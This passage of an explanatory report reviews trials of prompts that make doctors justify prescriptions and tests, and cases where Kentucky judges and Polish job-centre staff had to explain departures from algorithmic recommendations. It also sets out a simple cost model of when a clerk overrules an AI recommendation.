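The peer comparison group remained significantly better than the control group. The researchers suggest that doctors noticed when the pop-ups disappeared but might not have noticed when the emails stopped, and that the emails made careful prescribing part of how doctors saw themselves.

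### Opioids and older patients

A later trial tested a similar prompt on opioid painkillers and found no significant effect. Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, studied 22,616 patients with new pain, such as a sore back, who had not had an opioid in the past year. The patients were treated by 525 clinicians at 48 practices. Every clinician saw an alert with a guideline when ordering an opioid. Half the practices also required a written justification, and half sent comparison emails, with some practices doing both.

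| | No emails | Comparison emails |
|---|---|---|
| No justification | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Justification | 3.6% | 1.9% |

These are the shares of patients who received an opioid at the first visit. After adjustment for differences between practices, the odds of a prescription were 0.74 times as high with the justification requirement. The confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 1.18, so the requirement could have cut the odds by half or had no effect. The researchers had expected about 20% of patients to receive an opioid. Because so few did, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect.

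Unlike the antibiotic prompt, the opioid prompt did not insert a "no justification" sentence when the box was empty, because hospital committees had asked the researchers to leave it out. Doctors were told that their justification would be visible, but they could leave the box blank without drawing attention to it. This may be why the opioid prompt had less effect, but the trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

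The emails did have a significant effect (odds ratio 0.60), but the odds ratio was just as low before the first email went out. Kraemer and colleagues suggest that doctors were expecting the emails and had already changed their behavior. The practices might also have differed from the start, but the researchers couldn't check this because their pre-trial data were incomplete.

Prompts for doctors treating older patients had better results. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, studied 371 clinicians at 60 Chicago-area practices for 18 months. Alerts discouraged PSA tests for prostate cancer in men aged 76 and over, urine tests without a specific reason in women aged 65 and over, and overly aggressive diabetes treatment in patients aged 75 and over. Doctors who ordered either test anyway were asked for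 a reason, which appeared in the record under "Testing Justification". If they left the box empty, the words "No justification given" appeared instead.

Compared with education alone, the alerts lowered the annual rate of PSA testing by 8.7 tests per 100 men. The actual rate fell from 32.0 to 28.5 with the alerts and rose from 28.2 to 32.4 without them, so the alerts both reduced testing and prevented an increase. Diabetes overtreatment, for which doctors didn't have to give a reason, improved by only 1.4 per 100 patients. That fits the idea that the written reason mattered, but taking a patient off a drug is also a different decision from skipping a blood test.

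Urine tests without a recorded reason fell by 5.5 per 100 tested women, but the rate of urinalysis among all older women fell by only 1.0 per 100. Much of the change is probably due to doctors recording their reasons more often. Emergency visits for urinary infections did not rise significantly, which suggests that the drop in testing did little harm.

The alerts combined a request for a justification with warnings about harm and claims about what most colleagues do, so this trial can't isolate the effect of the written reason either. Persell and colleagues mention a trial of similar pop-ups that only stated the recommendations. It found no significant reduction in overuse. But they also cite a nonrandomized study of veterans' clinics in Los Angeles in which a simple recommendation did reduce PSA testing.

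HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that PSA testing rose again after the alerts stopped, while the improvement in urine testing lasted for the following year. Stephen Persell, who led the research, says in Northwestern University's *Reducing Unnecessary Care With Electronic Alerts* that the effect on PSA testing "dissipates quickly". The urine result may have lasted because doctors kept the habit of recording the symptom that justified the test, though neither report offers this explanation.

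Evidence from children's medicine is broadly consistent with this. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of randomized trials, found more consistent reductions in antibiotic prescribing from interventions with accountability and performance feedback than from digital tools alone. The review doesn't show how much a written reason contributes.

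### What doctors wrote in three pilots

The best description of what doctors type into these boxes is *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (2022), which analyzed 560 justifications that 50 clinicians wrote in three Chicago pilots in 2019, separate from the antibiotic trial. The pilots concerned opioids, risky medication in older patients, and unnecessary tests in older patients. The third pilot was for the trial with PSA and urine tests.

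The justifications averaged 28.7 characters, slightly shorter than "Tolerated in past, short course". Many gave only a diagnosis or symptom, such as "anxiety", and others used a stock phrase, most often a version of "benefits outweigh risk". One doctor wrote "covering for Dr. X". But some short reasons were still useful to a colleague, such as "migraine unresponsive to triptans, nsaids", which lists the treatments that had already failed. None of the published examples was a string of repeated letters like "CCCC".

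Doctors entered a reason in 64.2% of encounters and otherwise let the "no justification" sentence appear. They were most likely to give a reason for opioids (76% of alerts), then risky medication (42%) and unnecessary tests (21%). These rates imply that doctors gave a reason for only about half of all alerts, which is lower than 64.2%, perhaps because the alert count includes orders they canceled. Either way, many doctors were willing to let colleagues see that they had given no reason.

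Three physicians rated whether each reason supported the decision and marked 65% of the reasons as "uncertain". They saw only the text from the box, so a rater who read "anxiety" couldn't tell whether the patient had tried safer drugs, even if the rest of the record made this obvious. The rating is therefore a fair measure of how little the text explains by itself, but it doesn't tell us much about how well the doctors prescribed.

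The justifications in the antibiotic trial may have been better or worse. The trial's protocol included a plan to classify them and compare them with each clinician's prescribing rate, which would help show whether doctors who wrote weak reasons also prescribed badly.

### Why prescribing can improve while the text stays thin

A doctor who cancels an order, or never places it, writes no justification. Suppose that 12 of 100 patients with colds would get antibiotics without the prompt, and only 5 get them with it. A manager reading the five justifications could find them all vague and conclude that the prompt had failed, although it had prevented seven of the 12 unnecessary prescriptions.

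The reasons that remain are also a biased sample. Some come from doctors who may have excellent reasons because their patients are unusual, and others from doctors who don't mind what their colleagues think. It is hard to predict whether these reasons are better or worse, on average, than those doctors would write if they had to give one for every patient.

Doctors may have prescribed fewer antibiotics to avoid the effort of writing, since the prompt asked for a reason only when they prescribed one. The protocol by Persell and colleagues lists this among the ways the prompt might work. But typing 29 characters takes only a few seconds, and leaving the box blank is even quicker. Explaining to a disappointed patient why she isn't getting an antibiotic probably takes longer than either, so saving effort seems too weak a motive to explain the whole effect.

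They could instead be avoiding embarrassment. A doctor who knows that antibiotics don't cure colds may find it uncomfortable to write "patient wanted it" where the doctor in the next room can read it. If she leaves the box blank, the record will show that she gave no justification. She can avoid both by not prescribing. This only requires her to notice that she has no good reason to prescribe, not to write one or even think of one.

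The alert may also have worked just by reminding doctors of the guideline at the right moment. None of these trials compared visible justifications with hidden ones, so any effect of visibility is only inferred. Having a reader is evidently not enough to produce good text, since prescribers at the veterans' medical centers often sent pharmacists a blank reason.

### Careful thought, conformity and self-defense

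In an experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, expecting to explain their views to an audience whose opinions they didn't know made people more self-critical before they took a position but more one-sided afterwards. Participants who knew the audience's opinions in advance tended to shift their own stated views to match more closely, which saved them the trouble of thinking the issue through.

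Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reach their decisions, not only about the outcome.

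The antibiotic prompt meets only some of these conditions. A doctor's colleagues are well informed and have a good reason to read the record. But she knows what they are supposed to think, because the alert has just shown her the guideline. She will most likely conform and cancel the order because prescribing would look bad. This is close to satisficing, since she picks the answer that is easiest to defend. It leads to good decisions as long as the guideline is right for the patient. The researchers made that more likely by turning the alert off for patients with certain other illnesses.

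The alert also arrives after the doctor has placed the order, when the research predicts that she will defend her decision. Kraemer and colleagues found that doctors went ahead with 88% of opioid orders after seeing the guideline, and suspect that the doctors had already made up their minds. Many of the justifications from the Chicago pilots read like defenses, such as "Risks and benefits discussed," which sounds written with a future complaint in mind.

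After a few alerts, however, a doctor knows that ordering an antibiotic for a cold will bring up the prompt, and she can take this into account while she is still examining the patient. In the antibiotic trial, the introductory course had already described the prompt. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from orders that doctors never placed, which would not appear in any count of canceled orders.

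Accountability can also make people check automated advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. Students who were accountable for other parts of the task did not, so the effect depends on what people expect to be accountable for. In the finance office, a clerk who has to account for how many claims she clears might check the AI less.

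Professionals may respond less to accountability that someone else imposes than to accountability they already feel. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), an earlier study of airline pilots, found that telling them they would be accountable made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This fits the prescribing study researchers' explanation of why the effect of peer comparison lasted, since a doctor who sees herself as a careful prescriber doesn't need a pop-up to remind her.

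### Why an anonymous survey has no such effect

Survey researchers usually promise anonymity or confidentiality to get honest answers, particularly about embarrassing subjects. Under that promise, a respondent can write "don't know" in an open question without ever meeting the person who reads it or having colleagues think less of him. If he leaves the box empty, no note to that effect appears under his name.

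Unlike a survey respondent, a doctor can also change the decision she is asked to justify. If she can't think of a good reason for an antibiotic, she can choose not to prescribe it, and then she no longer has to give a reason. The antibiotic prompt probably worked mainly in this way. A respondent who can't think of a good answer can only write a bad one or skip the question, so survey research on thin answers doesn't capture this effect.

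People often give survey interviewers answers that make them look good, such as claiming to have voted when they didn't. This spoils the data because only the answer changes, but in a clinic the same wish to look good can lead a doctor to change the treatment.

The careless answers in the anonymous SLOW trial suggest that being a doctor isn't enough to create the effect. A claims clerk who signs her reasons also has no audience if they go into a file that nobody opens.

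### Justifications combined with an AI

A trial now under way combines accountable justifications with an AI system. Gellad, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*. Every week, a machine learning model estimates each patient's risk of an opioid overdose. The researchers randomly assigned 181 primary care practices to usual care, a flag on patients the model rates as high-risk, or the flag plus extra prompts. In the third group, doctors are asked for a written reason if they start one of these patients on an opioid, order a high dose, or combine an opioid with a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative).

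Doctors can dismiss the request, but it returns at the next relevant visit. If they write something, it doesn't appear again for three months. This gives doctors an incentive to write a reason but, unless someone reads it, a bad reason is rewarded as much as a good one. The third group also gets a prompt to prescribe naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, so a difference between the groups won't show what the written reasons contributed. Gellad and colleagues expect results by mid-2027.

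In this trial, the AI chooses which patients trigger a prompt, and the doctor justifies going against ordinary advice on safe prescribing. If she instead had to justify rejecting the AI's own recommendation, her wish to avoid showing colleagues a weak reason would push her to follow the AI even when it was wrong.

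## Officials made to explain departures from an algorithm's recommendation

From 2011, bail judges in Kentucky had to give a reason if they departed from a recommendation based on a risk score. Counselors in Polish job centers, who used a scoring tool from 2014 to 2019, reportedly had to justify any change to its result. Both tools just added up points, but the officials, like a clerk who has to explain only her disagreements with an AI, could avoid giving a reason by accepting the result. Many of the counselors treated the computer's result as final, while the judges departed from the recommendation in more than half of cases.

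### Profiles for unemployed people in Poland

The Polish tool sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, the tool scored 24 pieces of information about each person, such as age, disabilities and time out of work, from 0 to 8 each. Much of this information came from an interview with fixed answers, including 22 for a question about the main obstacle to finding work. The total score determined a person's profile, with 2% of people in the first, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

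*Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how the third profile labeled people as lacking "employment potential" and shut them out of most job programs. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2016), which summarizes research on 100 labor offices by the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, called for a right to appeal the result. Without one, a person with the wrong profile depended on a counselor's willingness to change it.

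Formally, counselors made the final decision. HIIG reports that the tool was originally meant only to advise them, but that the rules made profiles difficult to change and the software didn't match the law on how to change them. Mazur also found differences between Polish law and the algorithm, and took them as signs of political decision-making.

Counselors reportedly changed well under 1% of profiles. Neither HIIG nor GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) gives a rate or mentions a requirement to justify changes, so both the figure and the requirement are uncertain. There is better evidence that many counselors deferred to the tool. Both accounts report that many let the computer make the final decision, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' seminar announcement *Human in the loop* also refers to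 evidence that frontline staff relied too much on the algorithm.

Some counselors adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted. Staff chose the interview answers, so counselors may have changed the profile by choosing different answers, much as a doctor in the antibiotic trial could avoid a prompt by recording a different diagnosis. If so, a tiny rate of formal changes would make counselors look more deferential to the algorithm than they were.

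Counselors deferred to the tool even though 44% of job center staff said it was useless in their everyday work, according to an official evaluation cited by GISWatch. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that the tool used unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model, and that its formula followed the designers' assumptions instead of the results of their analysis. These flaws make the counselors' deference look like overreliance, although a badly built tool can still give many people a suitable profile. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind the tool in 2018, and the government dropped the tool a year later.

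### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

When the police arrest someone in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge within 24 hours, and the judge sets the terms of release in a few minutes. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how a new law changed these decisions in June 2011. Officers already calculated a risk score from a short checklist, mostly about the person's criminal record. The law made judges consider the risk level, and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, who made up 90% of cases. A judge who wanted to require money had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

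"Flight risk" is a legitimate concern, since one purpose of bail is to make sure people return to court. But the score already predicts whether someone will fail to appear or be rearrested, so a judge who gives this reason is mostly telling the officer that they disagree with the score. The court data don't include what judges said on the phone, so the number of sincere reasons can't be determined from them.

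Before the law, judges set no money bail in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. Albright (2024), in an earlier draft of the same paper, estimates that the law raised this share by about 15 percentage points. That implies that judges still set money bail, against the recommendation, in just over half of these cases during the law's first two years. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the median judge departed from the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. The two figures come from different samples, and the second is a median across judges rather than a share of all cases.

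The judges departed so often partly because following the law's recommendations would have required a large change in their decisions. The law recommended release without money bail for scores up to 13 out of 24. Albright calculates that recommending it only for scores below 4 would have matched the rate at which judges already granted it. With that cutoff, judges could have departed far less often while deciding much as before. A departure rate is therefore a poor measure of how independently officials think.

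The recommendation did influence the judges. Albright (2025) estimates that it increased release without money bail by 30–40% in cases near the cutoff, even after allowing for the possibility that some judges hadn't heard the risk level before the law required it. Albright also describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines. When a mistake made the recommended sentence too high or too low, it affected the sentence the judge gave, so judges can evidently err by following a recommendation as well as by departing from one.

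The effect of the Kentucky law soon weakened. According to The Intercept (2020), a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson found that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of this gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she said. They may have learned that a stock reason would always be accepted. But Kentucky also replaced its risk score in July 2013, so habit may not be the whole explanation.

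The law also had a much smaller effect on pretrial release than on money bail. The American Constitution Society reports that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%, presumably because many of those who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and been released anyway.

It is hard to say how many departures were mistakes. Albright cites an estimate that leaving bail decisions to an algorithm could cut jail populations by 42% with no increase in crime, which suggests that judges detain many people unnecessarily. But that estimate was not about Kentucky's simple checklist, and a judge may know something about a defendant that the checklist leaves out.

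In the 2024 draft, the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, the two groups had received similar treatment at the same risk scores. Most of the new gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. A supervisor who read the reasons one at a time could have found "flight risk" acceptable in every case and never noticed the gap.

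### Why the judges departed more readily

The two systems differed in too many ways for a clean comparison, but some explanations have better evidence than others.

There is fairly good evidence that authority helps explain why Kentucky judges departed from recommendations more often than Polish counselors did. The judges are elected and make the bail decision themselves, while the counselors were frontline staff working under rules that made a profile hard to change. The ease of giving a stock reason could also explain the difference, since a judge can say "flight risk" in a second. But the judges had both more authority and an easier procedure, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

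The evidence on workload is weaker. Polish job centers adopted the tool partly to become more efficient, which suggests that staff were under pressure, but neither HIIG nor GISWatch compares busy offices with quiet ones. Kentucky's judges had only a few minutes per case and still often departed from the recommendation, so being rushed doesn't always make officials defer. Rushed officials may instead do what they are used to doing. Many judges were used to requiring money, but counselors had no established way of assigning profiles because the profiles were new.

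There is little evidence about training. HIIG lists staff competencies among the factors that shaped how people used the Polish tool, but doesn't measure their effect. In Albright's 2024 draft, more experienced judges did not respond significantly differently to the recommendation, though experience on the bench is not the same as training in how to use a risk score.

Albright's main explanation is fear of blame. In a simplified version of the model, a judge requires money bail if:

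(chance of detention) × (cost of detaining) < (chance of misconduct) × (cost of a visible mistake)

In this invented example, points measure harm to the judge's reputation. Suppose that requiring money bail gives a 50% chance of detention, which does 3 points of harm, so the expected harm is 1.5. Releasing the defendant without money bail carries a 20% chance of a missed court date or new arrest, which does 10 points of harm, so the expected harm is 2 and the judge requires money bail. If the law recommends release, the judge can blame the legislature when something goes wrong. If this reduces the harm from a missed court date or new arrest to 6 points, the expected harm from release falls to 1.2, and the judge chooses release.

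Some of the evidence supports this account. For people facing minor charges with no risk factors, the label "low risk" gave judges little new information. Yet release without money bail rose by about 15 points in these cases, so the recommendation did more than provide information. Albright also mentions New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

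But the duty to give a reason began at the same time as the recommendation and applied to the same cases. Judges may have released more people partly to avoid explaining themselves, and Albright's comparison can't separate that motive from fear of blame. Judges who had faced an opponent in the 2010 election, and so might worry more about blame, did not respond significantly differently from other judges. That analysis covered only 94 judges, so it is weak evidence against the blame theory.

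Fear of blame could also explain why so many judges departed from the recommendation. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new crime in the community, so it is hard to show that the judge was wrong to require money. Departing was therefore safer for the judge's reputation. In Poland, a counselor who moved someone to a profile with more help would have been responsible for the change, while one who left the profile alone could point to the computer. This is speculation, because the Polish accounts don't report whether counselors feared blame.

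If the same applies to the claims clerk, her willingness to overrule the AI will depend on what it recommends. She might hardly ever overrule "refuse", because a wrongly paid claim may turn up in an audit, but overrule "pay" fairly readily, because a wrongly refused claim may only annoy a colleague.

### Reasons for disagreeing, for agreeing or for both

When officials must explain only their departures from an algorithm's recommendation, agreeing with it is the easiest option. How strongly this pushes them to agree depends on how much effort an explanation takes.

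Suppose the clerk has looked at a claim and thinks there is a probability p that the AI is wrong. Accepting a wrong recommendation costs her L, and overruling a correct one costs her M. Giving a reason costs her *a* if she agrees with the AI and *d* if she disagrees. Accepting has an expected cost of pL + *a*, and overruling has an expected cost of (1 − p)M + *d*. She should therefore overrule the AI when:

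p > (M + *d* − *a*) / (L + M)

The table shows how confident she must be that the AI is wrong before she overrules it, if either mistake would cost her $10.

| Reason required for | Giving a reason costs $0.05 | Giving a reason costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing only | 50.25% | 75% |
| Agreeing only | 49.75% | 25% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

Having to type two words to disagree makes almost no difference to an official's decision. But if disagreeing means filling in a long form and defending it to a manager, she will accept a recommendation that she thinks is 70% likely to be wrong. Kentucky's rule looks like the first column, and Poland's may have been closer to the second. Protection from blame can have a similar effect. If her manager is more forgiving of mistakes the AI recommended, so that they cost her only $5, she will need to be 67% sure that a recommendation is wrong before overruling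 it, even if she doesn't have to give a reason.

The formula leaves out any thinking the prompt causes. It also assumes the clerk has already formed a view of the claim. A clerk who accepts recommendations without reading them will never see a prompt that appears only when she disagrees.

Requiring reasons only for disagreement makes sense when the recommendation is usually better than what people would do otherwise. The researchers in the antibiotic trial wanted following the guideline to be easier than prescribing. Kentucky's legislature also wanted to change judges' decisions, because the number of people incarcerated had been rising. This requirement is much harder to defend for a tool as flawed as Poland's, or for any AI whose mistakes the user is supposed to catch.

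Requiring reasons only for agreement would target people who accept everything. But if the AI is right about 95% of claims, clerks would mostly be writing reasons for decisions that were already correct. If writing a reason takes effort, they would also have an incentive to reject good advice. An office could reduce both problems by asking for reasons on a random sample of agreements, as long as clerks don't know which claims are in the sample until they have decided.

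Requiring a reason for both accepting and rejecting a recommendation removes the imbalance between them. This approach also has the best direct evidence, since it improved students' decisions about AI writing suggestions. It leaves a more useful record too. If only disagreements need a reason, an auditor who finds a wrongly paid claim will have no explanation from the clerk who accepted the recommendation to pay it. The disadvantage is the extra time, especially when errors are rare.

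Researchers could directly test where to require explanations by giving clerks the same recommendations, some of them deliberately wrong, and randomly assigning each clerk to explain disagreements, agreements, both or neither. They would need to count the good recommendations clerks rejected as well as the bad ones they accepted.

*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, offers organizations tools for judging when a person's involvement in an automated decision is meaningful. The European Data Protection Supervisor followed with guidance on human oversight (EDPS, 2025). Whatever the standard, regulators could usefully check whether an official has to do more work to disagree with a system than to agree with it.

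Green (2022) proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it plans to use. An agency that lets officials overrule the algorithm if they explain why would also need evidence that they do overrule it when it is wrong.
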